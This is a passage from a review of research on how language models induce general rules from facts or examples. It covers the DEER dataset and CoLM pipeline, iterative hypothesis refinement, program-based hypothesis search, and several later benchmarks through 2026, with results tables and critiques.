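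This procedure guarantees that every set of facts has a rule to find, but it also makes the evidence one-sided, because nobody searched for exceptions. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024), which rewrites DEER as multiple-choice questions, includes the rule that a plant whose leaves have a wax coating is probably a xerophyte, a plant adapted to dry places. Taken literally, the rule is wrong, because nearly all land plants have some wax on their leaves, including the many that grow in wet places. Yet it would be easy to find passages about desert plants with waxy leaves that support it. The graduate students' check would not catch the error, because it tested whether the facts pointed to the rule, not whether the rule was true.

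Yang and colleagues included the 40% of rules whose facts are already general because such facts are common on the web, and a practical system should be able to use whatever facts it finds.

### Four criteria for a good rule

Yang and colleagues judge a rule by whether it is consistent with the facts, true of the world, more general than the facts, and not trivial. They take the first three criteria from philosophy, citing a 1989 textbook by Merrilee Salmon and a survey by the philosopher of science John Norton. They added the fourth because language models sometimes write incomplete sentences or repeat themselves.

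Norton (2003), in *A Little Survey of Induction*, sorts theories of induction into three families. In the oldest, an instance supports a generalisation, so some squirrels with bushy tails support the claim that all squirrels have them. In the second, which he calls hypothetical induction, a hypothesis gains support by entailing the evidence. The third uses probabilities. Yang and colleagues place their task in the second family, although the plant rule (three carnivorous plants have traps, so probably they all do) looks like a case of the first.

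The choice makes more sense for DEER's physics rules. Norton points out that instances alone cannot support a hypothesis that uses a different vocabulary from the evidence. Bright spots seen in a telescope, for example, are not instances of a hypothesis about planets. Hypothetical induction can support such a hypothesis, but it suffers from what he calls "indiscriminate confirmation". If a hypothesis entails the evidence, so does the same hypothesis with any irrelevant claim attached. The three plant passages would then support "carnivorous plants have traps, and the Moon is made of cheese" just as well as they support the rule about traps alone.

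Yang and colleagues use the same phrase more narrowly, for the failure to notice that a rule contradicts reality, and their remedy is to check each rule against common sense. This check removes the claim about cheese, which is false, but it leaves in irrelevant claims that are true, such as "and Paris is in France". The remedies that Norton surveys include preferring the simplest hypothesis or the one that best explains the evidence, and asking whether the evidence would have turned up anyway if the hypothesis were false. None of these has a counterpart in the four criteria.

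Still, Norton would probably not object to using background knowledge. He doubts that any single formal theory covers all induction, and argues that particular inductions depend on facts about their subject. On that view, a judge who knows some botany should use that knowledge.

The first author of the paper scored rules on these scales:

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
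| Consistent with the facts | Relevant and fully consistent | Adds something the facts lack, but which fits them | Conflicts with the facts, has nothing to do with them, or adds an obvious error |
| True of the world | Fits common sense | Fits it most of the time | Wrong, or right only occasionally |
| More general | Broader than the facts, or clearly an attempt to be | Copies a general fact, or the facts leave little room to generalise | Irrelevant, or no broader when a broader rule was easy to find |
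| Not trivial | (not used) | Complete, and the second half adds to the first | Incomplete, or the second half repeats the first |

Invented rules for the plant passages illustrate each criterion. "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably catches prey with its roots" conflicts with the passages, which describe leaves. "If a plant has leaves, then it probably eats insects" fits all three passages but is false. "If a plant is a Venus flytrap, then it probably eats insects" is true but no broader than the first passage. "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably is a carnivorous plant" is trivial.

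The scales for truth and consistency have some problems. A rule that is right most of the time gets only one point for truth, but DEER's rules contain the word "probably", so being right most of the time is enough to make them correct. A rule also loses a point for consistency if it adds information the facts lack, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of induction that requires the conclusion to go beyond its premises.

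### The CoLM pipeline

Chain-of-language-models (CoLM) proposes rules and then filters them, on the grounds that even people often make mistakes in induction and need to check their ideas. All five of its modules use GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The first module, the proposer, receives the facts, the template to fill, and a prompt with demonstrations of the task. It generates many candidate rules. Four filters, one for each criterion, then check each candidate. The filters for consistency and generality take the rule and a fact as input. The filters for truth and triviality take only the rule, since neither property depends on the facts. Because the filters are independent, they can run at the same time.

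Each filter uses a yes-or-no question. Its score, between 0 and 1, reflects how probable "yes" is as the model's next word compared with "no". A rule passes if it reaches every filter's threshold. Yang and colleagues found that setting a separate threshold for each filter worked better than using 0.5 for all of them. They chose the thresholds by trial on a small set of labelled rules, looking for values that gave good accuracy or F1 but excluding any that let through nearly all the rules or hardly any.

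Those labelled rules come from a second dataset, DEERLET. It has 846 rules that GPT-J wrote from DEER's facts, each with the first author's scores on the four criteria. Yang and colleagues used 546 of the rules to train the filters, 100 to set the thresholds and 200 to test the system. They chose GPT-J partly because its rules were mediocre overall, with enough good ones to be useful and enough bad ones to train the filters.

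They also threw out very short outputs before labelling. The paper gives the limit as 45 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That must be a mistake, perhaps for 45 characters, because the plant rule has fewer than 20 tokens. Almost everything below the limit was an incomplete sentence, and if those had been left in, the filters would have learned mainly to spot them.

Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical reading of the pipeline based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

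P(rule | facts) ≈ P(facts | rule) × P(rule)

The full formula also divides by P(facts), but this does not affect the ranking of rules proposed from the same facts, because P(facts) is the same for all of them. In this reading, the product of the consistency and generality scores stands for P(facts | rule), and the product of the truth and triviality scores stands for P(rule).

The truth score is a reasonable stand-in for how plausible a rule is before anyone looks at the facts. The generality score does not fit this Bayesian interpretation, because it is meant to favor broader rules, and a claim cannot be more probable than another claim it entails. For example, "all carnivorous plants have traps" entails "all sundews have traps", so it cannot be the more probable of the two, whatever the evidence. The generality filter represents what people want from a rule rather than how likely the rule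 is to be true.

The pipeline applies four separate thresholds and does not rank rules by the product of their four scores. The two methods can give different results. Suppose, for illustration, that all four thresholds are 0.5. A rule that scores 0.6 on every filter passes with a product of 0.13, while a rule that scores 0.95 on three filters and 0.45 on the fourth fails with a product of 0.39.

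### What the filters achieved

The human evaluation uses the first author's labels for the 200 test rules. Precision is the share of rules kept by the filters that are good, and recall is the share of all good rules that the filters keep. Yang and colleagues tested some filters with only examples in their prompts (in-context learning) and others that had been fine-tuned, with their parameters changed by further training on DEERLET. They did not fine-tune the proposer, because they wanted to see what an ordinary model could do and because specialised training can make a model worse at unfamiliar subjects.

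| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template filled with random phrases from the facts | 9.0% | 100% | 0.17 |
| Proposer alone | 45.0% | 100% | 0.62 |
| Proposer and four filters, examples in the prompt | 48.1% | 72.2% | 0.58 |
| Proposer and four filters, fine-tuned | 70.0% | 54.4% | 0.61 |
| Proposer and truth filter only, fine-tuned | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.67 |

In counts, these percentages mean that 90 of GPT-J's 200 rules were good. The fine-tuned filters let through 70 rules, of which 49 were good, so they removed 89 of the 110 bad rules but also 41 of the 90 good ones. F1 was slightly lower than with no filters. A single filter for truth had a higher F1.

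The filters without fine-tuning barely helped. They raised precision to 48.1%, compared with about 45% if rules had been discarded at random. When each filter was tested separately, GPT-J with examples in its prompt was less accurate than a program that always answers "yes". In judging whether rules were true, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 60% for the program. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's accuracy to 70.5%. A standard measure of shared vocabulary between rule and facts didn't help either, because its best setting accepted every rule.

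The improvement to 70% depends heavily on the 546 training labels. The first author labelled both the training rules and the test rules before running any experiments, so the labels could not have favoured one system over another. But the filters may have learned the first author's standards as well as anything more general about good rules. A second judge could have shown how much of the gain would carry over to another person's judgments.

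Before filtering, 63% of the proposer's rules were consistent with their facts, 60% were true, 83% were general and 86% were not trivial. After the fine-tuned filters, the figures were 81%, 80%, 94% and 97%. The proposer was fairly good at writing statements that looked like rules but much worse at writing true ones, and about one in five of the rules that passed the filters was still false. The random phrases scored 90% for consistency, better than any real system, because they came straight from the facts, but only 15% of them were true.

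The faults also tend to occur together. Based on the proposer's four figures, about 27% of its rules would have no fault if the faults were independent, but 45% counted as good. An incomplete sentence, for example, fails every criterion. Multiplying the four scores, as the Bayesian reading does, would therefore penalise some rules several times for a single defect.

Yang and colleagues argue that the lost recall matters little because the proposer takes little compute to run, so anyone who wants more good rules can generate more candidates. That works if the filters discard good rules more or less at random. If they consistently discard one kind, generating more candidates won't recover it. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open. Rules that are true but surprising seem most likely to be lost, since one filter rejects whatever conflicts with common sense. Few of DEER's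 rules would surprise a good student, so the dataset can't be used to measure how serious the problem is. It would matter much more for scientific hypotheses, the subject of the first author's later work.

### Topics, number of facts and size of model

For the finer comparisons Yang and colleagues used automatic scores, mainly METEOR, which measures how closely the wording of a generated rule matches the reference rule and tracks human judgement only loosely. Physics and history were the hardest subjects:

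| Topic | GPT-J as proposer | Random phrases from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 34.0 | 13.1 |
| Botany | 30.5 | 10.2 |
| Zoology | 29.3 | 9.7 |
| Geology | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| History | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| Physics | 18.7 | 11.4 |

Yang and colleagues explain that rules in physics and history vary more, are more abstract, and resemble their facts less. A physics item might give the masses of some objects and the force between them, with Newton's law of gravitation as the expected rule. In botany, the rule often reuses the wording of the facts, as the plant rule does.

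Abstraction is a believable explanation. Resemblance is less so, at least in wording, which the last column roughly measures. Random phrases from the facts match the reference rules slightly better in physics than in botany. The paper's explanation for why GPT-J did worse when the facts were already general has the same problem. The paper suggests that such facts often do not contain the content of the rule, but random phrases scored 12.8 on general facts and only 10.2 on specific ones.

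GPT-J scored 31.9 on the template "There exists __, which __" and 22.7 on "If __, then __". One would expect this difference if copying a fact is enough to fill in the first template.

The number of facts made almost no difference. GPT-J scored 25.1 with one short fact, 25.7 with two and 25.5 with three. Psychologists have found that people generalize more confidently from several similar cases than from one, and Yang and colleagues had expected the number to matter. They then randomly deleted either the first or the second half of each of the three facts, and the score fell only to 25.1. With a single full paragraph the score was 23.8, so extra text around the core sentences lowered it more than deleting half of each fact did.

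This result seems to count against the claim that the model was generalising across cases. A person who knew only that the Venus flytrap has a trap would have much less reason to believe that all carnivorous plants do. But the way DEER was built partly explains the result, since every fact had to be enough by itself to suggest the rule, and with three facts, one may supply what another has lost. METEOR may also be too insensitive to detect a modest improvement. The experiment does show that a model can score highly on DEER without comparing the three passages.

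Yang and colleagues also compared five related models of different sizes, from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. The proposer improved steadily up to six billion, and the filters began to help only at that size. Neither seemed to improve much between six and 20 billion. In an early trial with four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, scored by word overlap, the largest model did best, but the second smallest did worse than the smallest.

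The final version of the paper adds the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that is about the same size as GPT-J. With prompts alone, the whole pipeline scored 29.4 using LLaMA, compared with 27.7 on specific facts and 24.3 on general ones using GPT-J. The rules LLaMA proposed matched the references about as closely as GPT-J's did, scoring 24.9 against GPT-J's 25.6 and 24.6 for the two kinds of fact. The improvement came entirely from the filters, where LLaMA was better at judging rules.

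### DEER since 2022

Models like GPT-J are now far behind, so we can't infer from a precision of 45% how a 2026 model would handle the plant passages. Later researchers have used DEER, but often for other purposes. *Beyond Instruction Following* gives the model the rule and asks the model to apply it, for instance by choosing which of four animals probably lives in trees. This tests deduction, or at least instruction following. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses DEER as its sample of induction, alongside one dataset of deduction and one of abduction, to look for numerical patterns inside a model that correspond to each kind of reasoning.

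Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, compared GPT-4o with a human on several induction tasks, including DEER. They class DEER among the easier tasks because a model can use what it has memorised as a shortcut. For their main experiments they chose ARC, a set of puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule that a model is unlikely to have read in an encyclopedia. GPT-4o solved 19 of 100 ARC puzzles, while people average about 75%.

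Yang and colleagues hoped that their approach would eventually induce rules from the whole web, but they name choosing the evidence as the main obstacle. In DEER, somebody had already found three passages that belonged together and contained enough to support a rule. Most sets of three passages from ordinary web pages support no interesting rule, and CoLM has no module for choosing the ones that do.

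CoLM also has no way to improve a rule. When a filter rejects a candidate, the proposer gets no feedback about which filter rejected it or why. "If a plant has leaves, then it probably eats insects" needs only a narrower condition to become a good rule, but CoLM would discard it and go on to the next candidate.

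## Proposing, testing and revising rules from examples, 2022 to 2026

To repair a faulty rule, a system must find which cases the rule gets wrong, and prose passages seldom allow that. Much of the research since 2022 has therefore replaced passages with pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a list of numbers and the same list after a hidden change. Each pair is a fact, and the rule must turn every input into its output. A computer can run a candidate rule on held-out examples and count the mistakes. However, most of these tasks are puzzles that bear little resemblance to ordinary text, such as a passage about carnivorous plants.

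### Guessing the instruction

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, gave models five demonstrations of a task and asked what instruction would produce them. If the demonstrations turn "cat" into "c" and "house" into "h", a good answer is "Write the first letter of the word." To grade an instruction, they had a language model follow it on new inputs, without the demonstrations, and counted the correct outputs. This measure, execution accuracy, doesn't depend on a reference rule, so a good instruction gets full marks however it is worded.

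The best model on the 24 tasks was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its instructions scored 43.6, against 66.4 for instructions written by people. The original GPT-3 scored less than a tenth as high as people did.

Execution accuracy also depends on the model that carries out the instruction. That model can make mistakes even when the instruction is good, which probably explains part of the gap between 66.4 and 100. It can also answer correctly when the instruction is bad, and Honovich and colleagues found wrong instructions that scored well. For instance, a model told only to "answer positive or negative" would probably still judge the mood of a review.

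### A loop of proposals and corrections

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) added a step that CoLM lacks, which is revising the rules after testing them. In their method, iterative hypothesis refinement, a language model first proposes up to five rules for a set of seen examples. An interpreter, ordinary software that follows rules exactly, applies each rule to those examples. The method keeps the rule with the most correct outputs and shows the model each example that rule got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs. The model then proposes new rules. The loop ends when a rule fits every seen example, or after three rounds. The held-out examples are used only for grading.

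Here is a small invented task, based on an example in the paper. The seen examples are [2, 9, 5] → [2], [1, 7, 4] → [1] and [6, 3, 8] → [6]. Suppose the model proposes three rules in the first round:

| First-round rule | [2, 9, 5] | [1, 7, 4] | [6, 3, 8] | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the smallest number | [2] | [1] | [3] | 2 of 3 |
| Keep the even numbers | [2] | [4] | [6, 8] | 1 of 3 |
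| Keep the last number | [5] | [4] | [8] | 0 of 3 |

"Keep the smallest number" wins. The model learns that for [6, 3, 8] this rule gave [3] when the answer was [6], and it tries again:

| Second-round rule | [2, 9, 5] | [1, 7, 4] | [6, 3, 8] | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first number | [2] | [1] | [6] | 3 of 3 |
| Keep the smallest number, but if there is a 6, keep the 6 | [2] | [1] | [6] | 3 of 3 |

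Both rules now fit every example available to the loop, so those examples give no basis for choosing between them. A held-out example, [8, 2, 6] → [8], distinguishes the rules, because the patched rule outputs [6].

Qiu and colleagues found that when a rule failed on an example, the model tended to add an exception for that example when it should have started again. In one case, it changed "remove 2 from the list" to "remove 6 if the list contains it, and otherwise remove 2". A model that starts with entirely the wrong idea therefore seldom recovers.

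They tested the loop with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on four sets of puzzles. In ACRE, some objects switch on a light, and the rule lists which ones. In MiniSCAN, commands in made-up words translate into sequences of colours, and the rule is a small grammar. List Functions has 250 tasks like the one above. MiniARC is a five-by-five version of the ARC grid puzzles. The table gives the percentage of held-out examples that GPT-4 got right and, in brackets, the percentage of tasks in which it got all of them right.

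| Puzzles | Direct answers, no rule | One rule, no revision | Five rules a round, up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 (28.0) | 78.2 (45.0) | 82.5 (59.0) |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 (0.0) | 77.0 (46.0) | 93.3 (85.0) |
| List Functions | 65.1 (39.6) | 51.6 (42.4) | 71.2 (61.2) |
| MiniARC | 33.1 (13.8) | 5.9 (3.8) | 18.7 (14.6) |

The loop did best on three of the four. On MiniARC, GPT-4 got more examples right by answering directly, perhaps because some of those puzzles depend on matching patterns that are hard to put into words. Rules also held up better than direct answers when the held-out lists were longer than the seen ones, as one would expect if the rules were general.

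Proposing more candidate rules did not always help. On MiniSCAN, one rule per round scored 98.2, better than five. Qiu and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the rule that best fits the seen examples may do so by chance. The method also needs a capable model. The loop improved GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on ACRE and MiniSCAN, but both got fewer list examples right with it, and LLaMA-2 70B's score on lists fell from 30.5 to 9.2.

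People and GPT-4 wrote different kinds of rules for the same puzzles. In one MiniARC task, a yellow shape falls and completes a row, which disappears, as in Tetris. One person wrote that the object drops and any full row gets deleted. GPT-4 listed conditions for replacing numbers with 0 or 1, depending on their neighbours. Hints about movement, geometry and Tetris made some of its rules easier to read but no more accurate.

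### Rules as programs

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method, developed at about the same time, with more emphasis on writing programs. For each ARC puzzle, GPT-4 writes 64 hypotheses in English and then condenses them into eight. It writes eight Python programs for each condensed hypothesis, and the computer runs every program on the seen examples. If no program fits all the examples, GPT-4 receives the errors and revises its programs, up to three times.

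| Puzzles | Direct answers | Programs without English hypotheses | Hypotheses, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (100 puzzles) | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| 1D-ARC (108 puzzles in a single row) | 39.6% | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| List Functions (100 tasks) | 31% | 59% | 69% |

Most of the gain on lists and 1D-ARC came from programs, and the English hypotheses added another 10 to 12 points. The hypotheses added nothing on SyGuS, a set of 89 text-editing tasks like those that spreadsheet software automates. GPT-4 solved 94.3% of these tasks with or without the hypotheses.

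The condensing step is meant to save money, since testing one ARC hypothesis could cost $1.50 and testing all 64 could have cost $96 a puzzle. But the summaries were often vague, and some left out the correct hypothesis. GPT-4 had written a correct hypothesis for 49 of the 100 puzzles. The programs solved 33 puzzles when a person picked out the correct hypothesis, and 45 when people wrote the hypotheses themselves.

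A rule that is clear to a person can still be a poor specification for a program. For one puzzle, the human-written hypothesis mentioned a "color pattern" on the left, which GPT-4 interpreted as the first three columns. GPT-4's own hypothesis described a three-by-three coloured square and led to a correct program.

### Stating a rule and applying it

These experiments gave the models outside help in applying their rules. Qiu and colleagues took it away by giving GPT-4 its own rules and asking it to work out the held-out examples itself:

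| Puzzles | Software applies the rule | GPT-4 applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5 (59.0) | 77.8 (47.0) |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3 (85.0) | 67.6 (0.0) |
| List Functions | 71.2 (61.2) | 65.8 (50.0) |
| MiniARC | 18.7 (14.6) | 10.8 (5.4) |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models propose rules they do not understand, and their most striking result is the fall on MiniSCAN from 85% of tasks to none. The zero reflects a moderate error rate under a very strict measure, because a task counts only if all ten of its held-out examples are right. If GPT-4 gets each example right with probability 0.676, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only 2% of the time (0.676¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). Accuracy on individual examples still drops a lot, from 93.3% to 67.6%.

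"Understand" is also a strong word for the list tasks. GPT-4 translated the English rules into Python precisely enough for a computer to run, but made mistakes when it worked through the steps itself. People make such mistakes too, though the study did not test how often they misapply their own rules. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not close the gap, and on ACRE it reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 47% to 25%.

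The ARC experiments gave a similar result. GPT-4 solved 19% of the puzzles when it applied human-written hypotheses without writing a program, and 45% when it wrote programs from the same hypotheses. Some of that difference comes from extra attempts, because GPT-4 could try eight programs and revise them. Without revision, it solved 38%, still twice as many as it solved without programs.

A model that misapplies rules also tests them badly. Qiu and colleagues tried a version of the loop in which GPT-4 checked its own work, and this version scored 46.3 on MiniSCAN, lower than direct answers. This is a serious problem for rules like DEER's. No software can run them, so a loop would have to rely on a model or a person for testing, the step where GPT-4 was weakest.

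### A library of rules

In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested rules without an interpreter, by checking the answers they led to. Their method, Hypotheses-to-Theories, has two stages. In the induction stage, a model works through up to 2,000 training questions step by step and states each rule as it uses it. On CLUTRR, the family-relations dataset, a rule might be that a son's daughter is a granddaughter. A rule's confidence is the share of solutions containing it that reach the right answer, so a rule that appears in ten solutions, eight of them correct, has a confidence of 0.8. Rules that appear often enough and have high enough confidence go into a library. In the deduction stage, the model gets the library in its prompt and looks up rules as it answers new questions.

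The two counts closely resemble the support and confidence that AMIE uses, and Zhu and colleagues cite that work. The credit each rule gets is less exact here than in AMIE, because a solution may use several rules. A correct rule's confidence falls whenever a different step goes wrong, and a wrong rule's confidence rises if the answer happens to be right. These errors should matter less with enough questions. On CLUTRR, the method needed about 500 examples for a significant gain.

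| Questions, average accuracy | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4 with library | GPT-3.5, step by step | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 50.6 | 64.3 | 21.2 | 48.4 |
| Addition in bases 9, 11 and 16 | 57.4 | 78.4 | 20.8 | 23.7 |
| List Functions | 57.4 | 76.1 | 28.1 | 58.0 |

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rules' conclusions with random ones, GPT-4's score fell to 9.9 on CLUTRR and 23.7 on addition. GPT-4 was using the library's rules even when they were wrong, so the gains did not come merely from seeing what a rule looks like.

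GPT-3.5's results complicate the claim that models state rules better than they apply them. Using GPT-4's rules roughly doubled GPT-3.5's score on family relations and lists, so finding the rules had been the harder part. It gained almost nothing on addition, because it kept adding in decimal. How well a model applies a rule seems to depend heavily on the task and on whether the rule conflicts with what the model learned in training.

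In the addition tasks, a "rule" is typically the sum of two digits, such as 5 + A = F in base 16, where A stands for ten and F for fifteen. Each rule applies to any sum with those two digits in one column, but a library of such rules is only an addition table. It does not contain the one principle from which someone who understood number bases could derive every entry.

### Where the search goes wrong

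In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied in detail which steps in Hypothesis Search fail. They ran the method with GPT-4o on 100 list tasks that people had also done. Each task had eleven trials. On each trial, the model or person predicted one new output, with no examples in the first trial and ten in the last.

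| | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 0.521 |
| Hypothesis Search (GPT-4o) | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o writing a program directly | 0.359 |
| Codex, an older OpenAI model, writing a program directly | 0.322 |

The search came close to human accuracy, but one prediction could take 257 calls to the model. A model judge compared the 64 English hypotheses with the true rule and found a correct one in only 46.4% of trials. After the 64 were condensed to eight, the figure fell to 34.5%. Summarizing therefore lost the correct hypothesis in about a quarter of the trials that had one, the same weakness that had appeared on ARC.

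Programs still passed the held-out example in 37% of the trials where no hypothesis was correct. The model that writes the programs also sees the examples, so it can ignore a wrong hypothesis and find the true rule itself, or find a wrong rule that happens to give the right output. The latter must happen often, since the judge decided that 45.4% of the programs that passed their one held-out example did not match the true rule. The judge may have been wrong about some of them, but one held-out example is too few to establish that a program follows the true rule.

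Wang and colleagues had reported that, with one exception, programs that fitted all the seen examples also passed the test. In the 2025 counts, about a quarter of the trials that produced a program fitting every seen example failed on the held-out one. Some of those trials had few examples or none, so a program could follow many wrong rules and still fit. Fitting the examples is good evidence that a program is right only when the examples rule out most of the alternatives, as a full set of ARC grids usually does.

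### Right answers without the right rule

A model may also answer correctly without having any general rule. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models two questions about the same five examples, one about the rule and one about the output for a new input. The examples are short lists of digits that a program generates from simple operations such as adding, copying and swapping. The table shows the percentage of correct rules, followed by the percentage of correct answers, for lists of three, five and eight digits.

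| Model | Three digits | Five digits | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 / 68 | 58 / 63 | 46 / 42 |
| GPT-4o | 41 / 68 | 35 / 58 | 33 / 42 |
| Claude 3.5 | 44 / 79 | 22 / 65 | 24 / 46 |

In nearly every case, the models gave more correct answers than correct rules. Claude 3.5 answered 65% of the five-digit questions correctly but stated the correct rule for only 22%.

Li and colleagues conclude that models often reason from neighbours, which are examples they have seen that are close to the new input. Suppose the rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C]. A model that has seen [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] can guess that [3, 4, 7] gives [11, 11, 7] by adjusting the earlier answer, without finding the rule. The researchers found that neighbours improved accuracy, but only for nearby inputs.

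One objection is that an answer might be easier to guess than a rule. To check, Li and colleagues altered one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's share of correct answers fell from 66% to 15%, about as steeply as its share of correct rules, so blind guessing cannot explain its success. A partly correct rule could still explain it, because a model that inferred "add 7 to B" would get [3, 4, 7] right even though the grader would mark its rule wrong.

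Having the model state a rule before answering did not help either. On lists, with no worked demonstrations in the prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 76% to 56%. Hypothesis refinement did better, with 66% of rules and 79% of answers correct. The models did worst when the puzzles were written as everyday situations, such as a series of trades in which the digits became quantities of goods. GPT-4o scored 68% on three-digit questions written as plain lists and 37% on those written as stories, which suggests that results on lists overstate what the same models could do with text.

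### When some of the facts are wrong

Web pages contain mistakes, so a method for inducing rules from text has to tolerate them. Qiu and colleagues changed one or two numbers in the outputs of some list examples and measured how many tasks each model still solved completely:

| | No errors | 1 of 8 examples wrong | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one rule, no revision | 42.4% | 38.8% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
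| GPT-3.5, full loop | 35.6% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude 2, full loop | 36.0% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 4.4% |

A single wrong example more than halved the scores of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and GPT-4 also did substantially worse with the full loop of proposing, testing and revising rules. When GPT-4 wrote just one rule and never revised it, one wrong example lowered its score by less than four points.

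The loop's design probably makes the problem worse. If one of eight examples is wrong, the true rule fits only seven, and the loop sends it back for correction. A patched rule that reproduces the error fits all eight and is accepted. Inductive logic programming has the same weakness, which language models were supposed to avoid. A simple remedy would be to stop at a good fit instead of a perfect one, as rule miners such as Sherlock did, though this also makes real exceptions harder to notice.

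People had trouble with the wrong examples too. Raters compared how well rules written by GPT-4 and by crowdworkers fitted the examples. When one example in eight was wrong and no warning was given, the share of GPT-4's rules that raters judged at least as good as the human ones fell by 58%, and the equivalent share for people fell by 39%. A warning that some examples might be wrong reduced these falls to 31% and 34%, so it helped GPT-4 much more than people.

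### Rules that have to guide a plan

In June 2026, Zheng, Misra and colleagues released Hero's Journey, a text adventure in which a model has to find a rule and then act on it. The model reads accounts of earlier adventurers who each defeated a guardian. Every guardian has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as prophet. Class and role determine which weapon works in half the tasks, and a procedure in the other half, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon or drinking a potion afterwards. The model then faces a guardian with a new combination of class and role, and has to carry out the whole sequence of actions.

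The rules come in four forms. In the additive form, class and role each contribute to one quantity, such as the weapon's size. In the compositional form, class might set the size and role the colour. In the conditional form, class determines what role controls. In the override form, one special role cancels the usual rule. The accounts always contain enough information to work out the rule, but four misleading accounts that follow no pattern are mixed in.

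A model could succeed by trying every weapon, so the score rewards speed. If trying everything would take *n* attempts and the model succeeds on attempt *t*, it earns (*n*/*t* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With five possible weapons, success at the first attempt earns 1, at the third 0.17, and at the fifth nothing. (The paper's own worked example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which must be a slip.) The models also had to state the rule, and a model judge graded the statements. These are averages over the four forms, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

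| | Weapons: acting | Weapons: stating | Procedures: acting | Procedures: stating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

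On weapons, the two best models did as well as people, so their lower overall score in acting comes entirely from procedures. The human scores are rough because there were only seven participants, and some lost points by mistyping or taking a wrong turn after they had worked out the rule. The model scores probably understate what AI could do in 2026, because the two proprietary models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, are small, cheap versions, and a limit of 512 tokens per reply left little room for long reasoning.

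The models again did better on the tasks than at stating the rules. Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 on the override weapons and zero for stating the rule. To test whether models were using the rule at all, Zheng and colleagues varied how many useful accounts GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B could read. On most tasks, performance rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule and then levelled off, which is good evidence of induction. On the conditional weapons, performance peaked earlier and then fell. With only a few accounts, the right weapon was often one of the few mentioned, so a model could succeed by copying.

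GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy at naming the right procedure was 0.27 higher than its score for carrying one out. Qwen3.5-27B did better when carrying procedures out, because it could try things and see what happened. Replacing the fantasy names with nonsense words barely changed GPT-5.4-mini's results, so it was probably not relying on associations between, say, rangers and particular weapons.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the 2023 refinement method on two of the models. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the compositional weapons from 0.42 to 0.87, and GPT-5.4-mini improved slightly on three of the four weapon tasks. The method brought no reliable gain on procedures, and GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly lower with it on all four procedure tasks.

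## Rules from collections of documents, 2023 to 2026

The loop of proposing, testing and revising also works on ordinary prose if every text has a label. Suppose 1,600 hotel reviews are each labeled genuine or fake. A program can use a rule such as "fake reviews use more superlatives" to predict the label of every review, then count the mistakes. No single review states such a rule or gives it much support, so a system has to compare many reviews to find one. DEER did not require that comparison, because each of its passages was enough to suggest the rule.

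### How two collections differ

The simplest label for a text is which of two collections it belongs to. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a task called D5, in which a system receives two collections of texts and a goal, and describes a difference between the collections that is relevant to the goal. Given reviews of Air Canada and of its low-price subsidiary, the paper's system reported that reviews of the subsidiary more often mention a lack of legroom.

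The system first shows GPT-3 the goal and a few random texts from each collection, and repeats this with new samples until it has 60 hypotheses. A smaller model then reads individual texts and decides whether each hypothesis is true of them. The system keeps the hypotheses that are significantly more often true of one collection than of the other. The size of the difference is the hypothesis's validity:

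V(h) = (share of texts in A that fit h) − (share of texts in B that fit h)

The legroom hypothesis scored 0.16, as it would if 20% of the subsidiary's reviews and 4% of the parent company's mentioned the problem.

In D5, the system reads only half of each collection, and human raters test its hypotheses on the other half. Without this split, D5 would hardly count as induction, because a tally of texts the system has already read only summarises them.

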